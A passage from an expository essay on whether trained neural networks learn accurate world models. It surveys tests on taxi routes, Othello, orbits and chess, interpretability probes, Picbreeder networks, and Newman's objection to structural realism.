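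Marlene Berke and colleagues replied in 2022 that perception usually has to serve several independent goals, and that it doesn't change when the goal does. A stick looks the same whether a person wants it for firewood or as a weapon. In their simulations of evolution, the difference between perception tuned to payoffs and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals grew.

Suppose the animal at the water hole also bathes, and that the payoff for bathing equals the amount of water. The colours that were best for drinking are useless for bathing, because the average amount of water is 4.5 for both. Colours for "4 or less" and "5 or more" give an average payoff of 5.5. An animal that needs to drink and bathe could use both sets of colours. Together they divide the amounts into four bands, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, so they roughly indicate how much water there is, even though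 each set only helps the animal with one payoff.

The reply depends on the goals being different enough. If every goal rewarded the middle amounts, adding more goals would never teach the animal to distinguish 1 unit from 8. An animal with a separate sense for each goal wouldn't need a shared picture either. The random payoffs in Hoffman and his colleagues' argument are also questionable, because similar amounts of water or food usually have similar effects on an animal. This similarity tends to favour perceptions that group similar things together, even with only one goal.

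The theorems about agents depend on the same condition as Berke's reply. An agent with a single short-term goal can succeed without a model of its surroundings, just as an animal with a single payoff can do without a true picture of the water. As the range of demands grows, fewer wrong models can meet all of them, but only demands that depend on a part of the world test the model of that part. Further demands about the crank and the wheel would never reveal that someone had the number of gears wrong. But someone who thought a box of five gears held three would fail if asked to order a full set of replacements without opening it.

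## Trained networks tested against worlds whose structure is known

A model's structure is hard to check against the real world because nobody has a complete list of the world's states and the rules that connect them. Researchers can get around this by training a neural network on records from a small artificial world, such as a board game or a simulated solar system. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes little by little to reduce the program's errors. Because the researchers know the artificial world's rules and its state at every moment, they can score the network's predictions and its structure separately.

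Most of the networks in these studies read a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and assign a probability to each possible next token. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do the same with text. Many of the networks studied are transformers, a design that can use every earlier token at once.

In machine learning, a "world model" is a system's learned internal model of the process that generates its data. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic World Modeling* that researchers use the term differently. A video researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its pictures look, while someone who trains agents may judge it by how well the agents perform. Chu and colleagues distinguish predictors, which take one step at a time, from simulators, which can string many steps together without breaking the laws of their domain.

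### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

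The researchers made three sets of training routes: the shortest routes, routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the length of some streets, and random walks. They trained transformers on each set and tested them on new pairs of starts and destinations. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the networks' routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time. Nearly 100 per cent of the single turns that the researchers checked were legal.

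Vafa and colleagues prove that a network which always gets the exact set of legal next tokens right has recovered all the rules. But a network can be almost perfect at this and still have recovered hardly any of them. Their example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, in which players drop discs until the whole board is full. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, so that it can have any of 1,001 heights. The share of boards with no full column is

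$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^{7} \approx 0.993.$$

A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will always make a legal move on more than 99 per cent of boards.

To find such failures, Vafa and colleagues looked at longer continuations, an idea they took from Myhill and Nerode's work on machines that accept strings. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same continuations. Two routes that reach different states should differ in at least one continuation. The researchers counted a continuation as acceptable to the network if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. Their results were:

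| Training routes | Legal next turns | Pairs in the same state treated alike | Real differences between states found | Differences drawn that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A predictor whose only fault was storing more than it needed, like the three-state machine for the golden mean process, would pass the test on pairs in the same state. The taxi networks failed it because their forecasts differed after two routes to the same state, so they were wrong about which routes were possible.

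Some of the low scores may reflect the training data. A network trained only on shortest routes has no examples of legal but wasteful turns, so it has little basis for telling them from turns that don't exist. This could explain why it missed so many real differences between states, but not why it accepted different continuations after two routes to the same place.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their method kept the real intersections and used real streets whenever it could, adding a false street only when a route required one. The map from the network trained on random routes had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to pass over the streets between their ends. To check whether isolated errors could cause this, the researchers inserted random errors into valid routes at the network's own error rate. The resulting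 map was much closer to the real one.

The researchers then tested the networks with detours, sometimes replacing the turn a network had chosen with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. When they did this at 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. At 10 per cent of turns it fell to 6 per cent, and at 50 per cent to zero. The training routes in that set averaged about 40 tokens, so at the 1 per cent rate roughly a third of routes would include a detour. That suggests a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The network trained on random routes still completed about half its routes when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns.

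Networks trained on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, showed a similar contrast. One network learned from championship games and another from artificially generated ones. Both chose legal moves almost every time, but only the second did well on the tests of longer continuations. Vafa suggests in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that random play covers all possible moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid.

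### The inductive bias probe

A network that has learned the structure of its world should be able to use that structure for new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favor some patterns over others when extrapolating from data that fit more than one. Someone who understands gravity, for instance, will extrapolate from a few measurements consistently with the law of gravity.

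One of their artificial worlds shows how the test works. A counter starts at the left end of a line with five positions, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it where it is. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" are different sequences, but both put the counter in position 2. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the world model to test for, which means choosing a rule $\phi$ that assigns a state to every sequence. Here, $\phi$ gives the counter's position.
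2. Label every state 0 or 1 at random, and give 100 sequences the labels of the states they lead to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on those 100 examples, which means training it a little further so that it outputs labels.
4. Record the labels that the copy gives to other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

Write $\hat m(x)$ for the label that a copy gives to sequence $x$. The researchers then calculate two scores over all the repetitions:

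$$R = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big), \qquad D = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

$R$ is high if sequences that lead to the same state get the same label, and $D$ is high if sequences that lead to different states often get different labels. Both scores are needed, because a network that labelled everything 1 would have a perfect $R$. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

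The probe measures whether the network's guesses follow the states that $\phi$ picks out. It doesn't measure accuracy, because no single repetition has a correct answer for states missing from its 100 examples. Researchers therefore have to propose a world model before they can test for it, and a network that fails may be using some other structure that nobody has proposed.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

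Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which allowed him to predict their positions. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn that law.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. It learned to predict the next position in sequences recorded at intervals of a week or six months. On new solar systems its $R^2$ was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

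That figure should be compared with a baseline, because planets often move little between observations. Going by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, repeating a planet's last position would give an $R^2$ of about 0.998. The network's average squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

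In Newton's theory, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For the inductive bias probe, the researchers used labels that were simple functions of this state. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

The researchers also tested the network on force itself. According to Newton's law, the force between a star and a planet is

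$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on known forces from thousands of simulated systems and had it predict others. Then they ran a program that searches for a formula relating those predictions to the masses and the distance. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them wrong:

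| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left[\sin\left(\dfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right] \times \dfrac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

These formulas don't show how the network calculates, because the search program always returns its best guess, even if the predictions follow no simple law. The formula for sample 2 depends on only one of the masses, and the formula for sample 5 depends on only the other. A planet in the simulation has at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so one of those two formulas is practically constant in units of the Sun's mass. The table is better evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law than that the network uses five other laws.

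A light planet's mass has practically no effect on its own orbit, so the network couldn't learn it from a record of positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from every orbit in the test. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the network only had to learn how the force varied with distance. The researchers also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which do affect the motion. That network did just as badly on the probe, and the formula search gave a force that was proportional to one mass and shrank exponentially with distance.

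For comparison, the researchers gave the true states to a simple program that predicts each force from the two most similar examples. The formula search recovered Newton's law from this program's predictions in all five samples, so the method can find the law when the predictions follow it. But the program had an advantage, because it received the masses and distances directly, while the network had to work them out from the positions.

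### Groups of states with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on five designs of network trained on the five-position line and on Othello. The other four designs pass along a running summary of the sequence instead of looking back at every token. All five designs chose legal moves 100 per cent of the time on the line and more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello. Their scores on the probe were much lower:

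| Design | Line, $R$ | Line, $D$ | Othello, $R$ | Othello, $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

For comparison, a transformer not trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the Othello test. Learning to make legal moves left its $R$ about the same and made its $D$ worse.

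The choice of random labels might explain part of this. Suppose a network accurately represents every square on the board and predicts similar labels for similar boards. This is usually a sensible way to extrapolate, but it would lower $D$ when the labels are random. It would not lower $R$, because two sequences that lead to the same board agree on every square. Since $R$ was well below 1, the networks' outputs must have depended on something besides the board, such as the order of the moves.

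The networks had still learned something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to predict whether black or white had more discs, the transformer already trained on games was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one trained from scratch. Training on games first improved results on all three such tasks they tried, for all five designs. Designs that did better on the probe also tended to do better on these tasks, but five designs are too few to establish a reliable pattern.

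Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks tend to extrapolate from groups of states that have the same legal next moves, rather than from the true states. On the line, the counter can move left, move right or stay at positions 2, 3 and 4, whereas each end rules out one move. They found that for the transformer in Othello, $D$ was 0.46 for pairs of states with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. The difference went in the same direction for every design in both worlds.

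Networks fine-tuned to output the whole Othello board often made mistakes, but many of their incorrect boards allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones.

One would expect this from training that rewards only the next prediction, because predicting the next symbol takes fewer distinctions than predicting everything that follows, as with the sequence that repeats 0, 0, 1. But the networks can't have merged those states completely, because a network that didn't distinguish position 2 from position 4 would sometimes have moved the counter off the end of the line, and none of them did. The grouping seems to describe how the networks extrapolate to new tasks, not all the distinctions they make.

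### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each token, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the published network's lists with a weighted sum, they got an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network without an accurate map of positions can't reliably calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

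More bins make the map harder to learn. In a simpler task, with points moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}},$$

where $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ is the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

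They then gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first this made long predictions worse, because each prediction became part of the input for the next, and small errors built up until the planet fell into the Sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

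Even so, force didn't emerge clearly inside the networks until Liu and colleagues limited how far back they could look. Newton's laws show why that limit matters. For a planet at position $\mathbf{r}_t$ and a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $M$ is the mass of the star. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term is the pull of gravity. A network that sees only the last two positions therefore has to calculate something like the force. A network that sees 100 positions can also find the ellipse that passes through them and follow it round.

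Liu and colleagues looked for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse using probes, which are small predictors trained to read a chosen quantity off a network's internal activity. In the network that saw two positions, the probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the ellipse's size and shape with about 0.9. In the network that saw 100 positions, they recovered the ellipse's size and shape with about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first network a Newtonian world model and the second a Keplerian one. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between them by predictive accuracy would therefore pick the network in which the force is harder to find.

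It would be a mistake to call the ellipse model false. An undisturbed planet really does move in an ellipse, and someone who knows $GM$ can calculate the ellipse from the planet's position and velocity at any moment. For example, half the length of the ellipse, $a$, satisfies

$$\frac{1}{a} = \frac{2}{r} - \frac{v^2}{GM},$$

where $v$ is the planet's speed. One can also go the other way, from the ellipse and the planet's place on it to its velocity, if one knows which way round it goes. The two models therefore describe the same states in different terms, as long as nothing disturbs the planet.

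The two models would make different predictions if something disturbed the planet. Suppose a passing object gives it a sudden push. After two more observations, a network that looks back only two steps has all the information it needs to predict the new orbit. A network that looks back 100 steps has a record that mixes the old ellipse with the new one, which its training has not prepared it for. An ellipse also doesn't show how a second planet would affect the first, the kind of effect Le Verrier used to find Neptune. So the ellipse model has the right states for an undisturbed planet but doesn't represent what causes its motion. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian kind of model would generalise to radically new conditions.

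Their work doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the two teams measured different things. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier finding as a failure of force to appear in the network's internal representations. But the inductive bias probe tests what happens when a network learns a new task, not what its representations contain. A network could represent force in an easily readable form and still not use it for new tasks, and Liu and colleagues didn't run the probe on their network. They also used an easier world, where every star had the same mass. In the earlier simulations the star's mass varied, so two positions would not have been enough to predict the next one.

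### Chess against an opponent looking for mistakes

Test games usually come from the same source as the training games, so they may never reach the positions where a network makes mistakes. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for those positions. They trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million parameters, on lists of chess moves, using six collections of games and four training methods. On ordinary test games, the transformers trained on the largest collections chose a legal move between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time.

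Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every possible legal sequence of moves. To look for failures, they had a program play white against each network. On each turn, the program picked the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The program won as soon as the network made an illegal move. None of the 24 networks was sound, and the program beat most of them in nearly every game.

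A single mistake is enough to fail the standard of soundness, so how the failures depended on the opening is more informative. The strongest-looking network had learned from 16 million games between human players, and it lost a little under 40 per cent of its games when they began with ten moves from a training game. When Balogh and Jelasity used random legal moves instead, the network lost 67 per cent of the games that opened with 20 such moves and 86 per cent of those that opened with 60.

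They suggest that networks trained on good players' games seem sound because their sensible moves keep the game close to positions seen in training. This adds to what Vafa and colleagues found in Othello. Training on good play can make a network's errors harder to find in familiar positions, even though the network hasn't learned the rules in a form that applies to every position.

Many of the chess networks also became unreliable as soon as a game ran longer than 150 moves, the limit in the training data. The number of moves already played makes almost no difference to how the pieces can move, so Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the networks don't work from an abstract picture of the board. A simpler explanation may be that training never adjusted the parameters the networks use past that limit. The networks follow the design of GPT-2, an early language model, which has separate parameters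 for each place in a sequence, and no training game reached those later places.

Probes that read the position of every piece from a network's internal activity gave better evidence. A second opponent was designed to cause illegal moves by choosing moves that made the probe misread the board, but it worked poorly. When the network trained on human games did make an illegal move against this opponent, the move was usually also illegal on the board as the probe read it. In most of these cases, the network contained enough information to rule out the move but made it anyway.

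### Tests on language models

Large language models are very different from networks trained only on chess moves or orbits, because their training text includes explanations of chess and gravity. Researchers have tried some of the same tests on them. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about where three people were sitting. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the arrangement. But when two incomplete sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further statements after both sets only 21 per cent of the time.

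In an appendix to the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested three models that reason in writing before they answer (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force on it at ten of them, and asked for the other values. The prompt explained that the planet was orbiting a sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. A model that guessed this could have used the ten examples to find the one unknown constant in the inverse-square law, then calculated the rest. Most of the models' answers were poor. The models can presumably state Newton's law when asked, so the result suggests that they failed to recognise that it applied here. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

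In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five newer language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to read a description of a situation and write a world model of it that a computer could run. Each world model had to list the players, the possible states, the actions and the probability of each result. Researchers can directly inspect a world model written out this way.

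One part of the study used nine simple games for which the researchers had written reference models. Each language model made three attempts at each game, which produced 135 world models in total. Of these, 134 passed mechanical checks, such as whether the probabilities added up to one and whether the states and actions were consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The researchers also scored each world model from 0 to 1, based on how much of the reference it reproduced and how much of its content the reference justified. The average score was 0.37. All 135 passed an automated checklist of elements that each game should contain, so the checklist didn't detect these differences.

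The most common problem in the games was extra structure. All 27 of Claude Opus 5's world models ran correctly, but only one matched the reference, and their average score was 0.17, the lowest of the five. In one game it added its own bid amounts, although the instructions ruled this out, and produced a model with 101 states. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the reference 8 times and averaged 0.50. Llama 3.3, an older and presumably less capable model, matched it 9 times and averaged 0.47.

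A low score doesn't always mean that a world model is wrong. The scoring ignores differences in names, but it penalises a model that splits one state of the reference into two, even if the split makes no difference to what can happen. The three-state machine for the golden mean process, for example, would lose marks if the two-state one were the reference. Average scores varied more between games, from 0.10 to 0.63, than between language models, which Djaffal and colleagues take as a sign that some of the descriptions allow several reasonable models. The invented bids are a clearer error, because they change what the players can do. The researchers had also turned off the language models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 can do.

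None of these tests shows whether a leading language model has an accurate internal model of the world. A world model that a language model writes out may differ from whatever it uses to answer other questions. The full inductive bias probe would come closer, but it requires fine-tuning many copies of a model, which Vafa and colleagues couldn't do with models that companies keep private. The probe also requires a list of true states, which researchers have for Othello but not for most of what people discuss with a chatbot.

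The small networks each learned from one type of record, with no explanations and no way to reason in steps or run a program to check an answer. We therefore can't infer from their failures how often larger systems fail in the same way, or from the good results on artificially generated Othello games that larger systems succeed. But one network that predicts with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 without having learned the force law is enough to refute the general claim that a sufficiently accurate predictor must have learned the laws behind its data.

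Researchers can test whether a model correctly predicts the effects of actions even when nobody can list the true states. Chen and Zhu describe WorldEval, a test of this kind for systems that generate video of what a robot would see. Researchers run several robot control programs inside the generated world, rank them by performance, and compare that ranking with the programs' ranking on real robots. The two rankings agree closely. This suggests that the generated world responds to a robot's actions in roughly the right way, at least for the kinds of task tested. But the rankings could also agree if the generated world's physics were wrong in a way that reduced every program's performance equally.

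## Looking inside a model, and why a match can be an artefact of the mapping

WorldEval assesses a generated world only by its outputs. Researchers can also read every number inside a trained network, change any of them and run the network again.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compare pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour.

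The first network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed a visitor 15 images, and the visitor chose one or more as parents. A program then made the next generation by randomly altering the networks that generated the parents. It changed their weights, which set how strongly one unit of a network affects another, and sometimes added units or connections. Visitors chose whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

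To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into layers without changing what it computes. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by the usual method, gradient descent, until it drew the same skull.

One can also picture each unit by colouring every pixel according to the unit's activity there. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and lasts until the output. Different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and the two sides don't match until the final layer.

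Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the bred network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull and almost always breaks its symmetry.

A simpler case shows why the same output can respond so differently. Consider the functions

$$f(x) = k\,|x| \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = a\max(0,x) + b\max(0,-x).$$

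If $k$, $a$ and $b$ are all 1, the two functions agree for every $x$. Raising $k$ to 1.1 makes both sides of $f$ steeper, but raising $a$ to 1.1 makes only the right side of $g$ steeper. The symmetry of $f$ is built into its formula, whereas $g$ is symmetric only because $a$ and $b$ happen to be equal.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure "fractured" because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because features that ought to be independent affect one another. They chose which weight changes to illustrate. They tried to pick examples that were typical but showed each network at its best, and they published the full set so that others can check.

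The trained skull still lost its shape, and the bred one still varied in meaningful ways, when Kumar and colleagues looked beyond single units. They tried another set of axes, since some rotation of the units, like the rotation of the two hidden causes behind the school tests, might have revealed an organised skull. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how one describes the units.

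The comparison shows that networks can behave identically and have very different internal structures, but not how often training produces disorganised ones. Picbreeder's visitors also tended to keep pictures whose offspring looked interesting, so they were indirectly selecting networks that produce good variations.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) qualify the contrast. When they kept the bred network's pattern of connections and trained new weights by gradient descent, some units became symmetric. They got a similar result from an ordinary network by repeatedly removing units that nearly duplicated others and retraining the rest. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343. The number of layers at which the method worked best differed from picture to picture.

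Do and colleagues scored their networks by changing each weight slightly and asking an AI system whether the image still showed a skull. Networks reduced to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero. The score is a rough guide, since a weight that hardly affects the picture would also pass.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. They found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. Six trials on an old model are weak evidence. The researchers accept that such errors become harder to find as models grow, but they worry that the fractured structure could remain after the errors disappear, as it does in a network that draws a perfect skull.

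### What happens when the networks learn something new

Even if two networks behave identically, their internal structure may matter when they are trained further. Networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether well-organised networks forget less.

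They trained each network on only one part of the picture, first towards an altered version and then back to the original. For the skull, the altered version had an open mouth. After each round they measured the error in the rest of the picture. Over 30 rounds, the bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the face drawn by the conventionally trained network gradually degraded. The bred networks also did better with a butterfly and an apple.

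The advantage depended on what the networks had to learn. When the altered picture had an X painted across one side of the skull, the bred network forgot badly too. Lehman and Stanley found the same limit with networks that computed $|x|$, which they trained only on positive values of $x$. A network built by hand to contain the symmetry forgot little when they changed the slope in small steps, but it lost its advantage when they trained it on a saw-tooth shape.

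Lehman and Stanley made most of the altered pictures by changing a single weight in the bred network, so that network could have succeeded just by moving the same weight back and forth. They checked, and that weight was not among those that moved most. They also used an image-editing program to produce a skull with a smaller nose and another with an open mouth. The bred network still forgot less, although not every edited picture they tried worked equally well. Adding spare units to the bred network made it forget more, even though it drew the same picture at first.

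The test is better at detecting entanglement than duplication. The function $g$ above stores its two sides separately, so training it on positive values would leave $b$ unchanged and cause no forgetting. A network could therefore pass this test without representing the symmetry.

### Any structure from any four things

People who say that one unit of the bred network stands for the skull's mouth are pairing a part of the network with a part of a face. Whether we can learn anything from such a pairing depends on how freely we may choose it. Philosophers encountered this problem long before there were networks to inspect.

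In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared such knowledge to what a blind man could be told about a picture, then argued that it amounts to almost no knowledge.

Suppose a theory claims only that the world contains four things and that some relation puts them in order, from first to last. Take any four things, such as a teapot, a brick, a key and a cloud. Now make up a relation, "precedes", by listing the pairs for which it holds:

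- the teapot precedes the brick, the key and the cloud;
- the brick precedes the key and the cloud;
- the key precedes the cloud.

This relation is an ordering. Of any two objects, exactly one precedes the other, and if A precedes B and B precedes C, then A precedes C. The theory is therefore true of these four objects, and would be true of any other four.

A different list can give a different structure. Newman's own example is a relation that holds between one object and each of three others, but between no other pairs. The teapot, brick, key and cloud have that structure if we list only the pairs that link the teapot to each of the others. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and a list can include or omit each pair, so there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible relations. Together they cover every structure that a two-place relation can have on four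 things.

The general claim has the form "there is a relation $R$ such that the world, with respect to $R$, has structure $W$". Newman pointed out that this is true of any collection with the right number of members, so we learn from it only how many things there are in the world. Similarly, three screws in the lid of a gearbox are enough to make it true that some parts of the gearbox stand in *some* relation that has the same structure as three gears in a line.

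According to Votsis in *Is Structure Not Enough*, philosophers hardly noticed Newman's paper until William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the argument in 1985. They directed it at structural realists who would state a scientific theory by replacing each term for something unobservable with "there is something such that". The resulting statement means little more than that the theory is right about observable things and that the world contains enough other things.

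### What it costs to answer Newman

One reply is that the theory is about natural relations, such as being heavier or nearer, so a made-up list of pairs doesn't count. Someone who replies this way has to explain what makes a relation natural without appealing to structure. Newman considered a version of this reply and thought it would end in a distinction between "important" and "trivial" relations, which is much harder to defend. Excluding lists may not be enough either. Any four objects with different weights can be ordered by weight, so the claim that some natural relation orders them still rules out almost nothing.

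Naming the relation and fixing its meaning by observation is more effective. "The teapot is to the left of the brick" can be false because people learned what "left of" means from cases they could see. But we then have to give up the doctrine that we know only structure, since we also know which relation has that structure. For things nobody can see, we still need a reason to think that the same relation holds among them.

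Russell seems to have accepted something like this. People usually read his letter to Newman of 24 April 1928 as conceding the point and explaining that he had always assumed some continuity in space and time between perceptions and the physical world. In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, Landini (2017) disputes part of that reading, arguing that a crucial "not" is missing from the published letter.

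In *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, Lutz (2017) identifies an interpretation of structural knowledge that makes it far from trivial. On this interpretation, we know how the relations among things are arranged but not which thing is which. For example, someone might know that exactly one of four people is acquainted with all the others without knowing who it is. The relation must be specified, as acquaintance is here.

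The relation could also be a causal one. Russell had used the term "causal continuity" for the relation that orders physical events, but Newman replied that naming it doesn't help, because if we know only its structure, the name applies to any relation with that structure. To give a causal relation content, we need a way to find out whether it holds. In an open gearbox, we can hold one gear still and see which others stop. The screws in the lid fail that test however we label them. But the test requires access to the parts and an agreed list of which parts and interventions count.

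### Reading a quantity that the network doesn't use

Researchers who look inside a network also have to choose a pairing. They often use probes, like those that recovered the force from the orbit networks. A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but the network may not use it.

Suppose one layer of a network holds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and the output depends only on $a$. A probe that can multiply will correctly report whether the two numbers differ, because

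$$a + b - 2ab$$

is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The network never works this out. The probe does. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activities, can't detect whether $a$ and $b$ differ. But it can report $b$, which has no effect on the output either.

If a layer preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe can compute from it anything computable from the input. Researchers have therefore tried limiting what probes can memorise, or weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, say that nobody has settled how to make this trade-off.

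In an early test case, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of Othello moves, without ever showing it a board, and found that non-linear probes could read the board from its internal activity. They also altered the activity so that the probe read a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board. This change is much better evidence than a successful reading alone that the network uses the information the probe reads.

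Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then showed that a linear probe could recover the board if it looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, both for a disc's colour and for whose turn it is, then a disc belongs to the player about to move when the product of the two numbers is 1. A network that stores "mine" in a simple form therefore stores "black" only as a product, which a linear probe can't compute. Whether a restricted probe succeeds thus depends on which labels it looks for, even though both sets describe the same board.

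In 2024, a post titled *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that the network works out the board from many separate rules, each covering a small part of it, instead of one general rule for turning discs over. The three findings are compatible, because a probe can read the right board, and the network can use it, even if the network worked it out from many narrow rules. These rules may fail in unusual positions.

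Later work on chess was less encouraging about probes. Balogh and Jelasity, whose chess networks looked sound until an opponent searched for their mistakes, compared the change to a network's final layer that would improve its next move with the change that would improve a linear probe's reading of the board. The directions of the two changes were, on average, almost perpendicular in all 24 networks. Training a network and a probe together did very little to prevent illegal moves. They conclude that in most of the networks, the board as read by the probe plays no causal part in choosing a move.

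That conclusion may be too strong. The final layer has 768 dimensions, and in so many dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the measurement showed no sign of a link but couldn't rule one out. The probe also read only the final layer, and a network could use the board in earlier layers but not in the last.

### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction is a more demanding way to check a proposed account of a network. Researchers write down an algorithm, including its intermediate steps, that might describe what the network does. They then change the network's internal state and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies.

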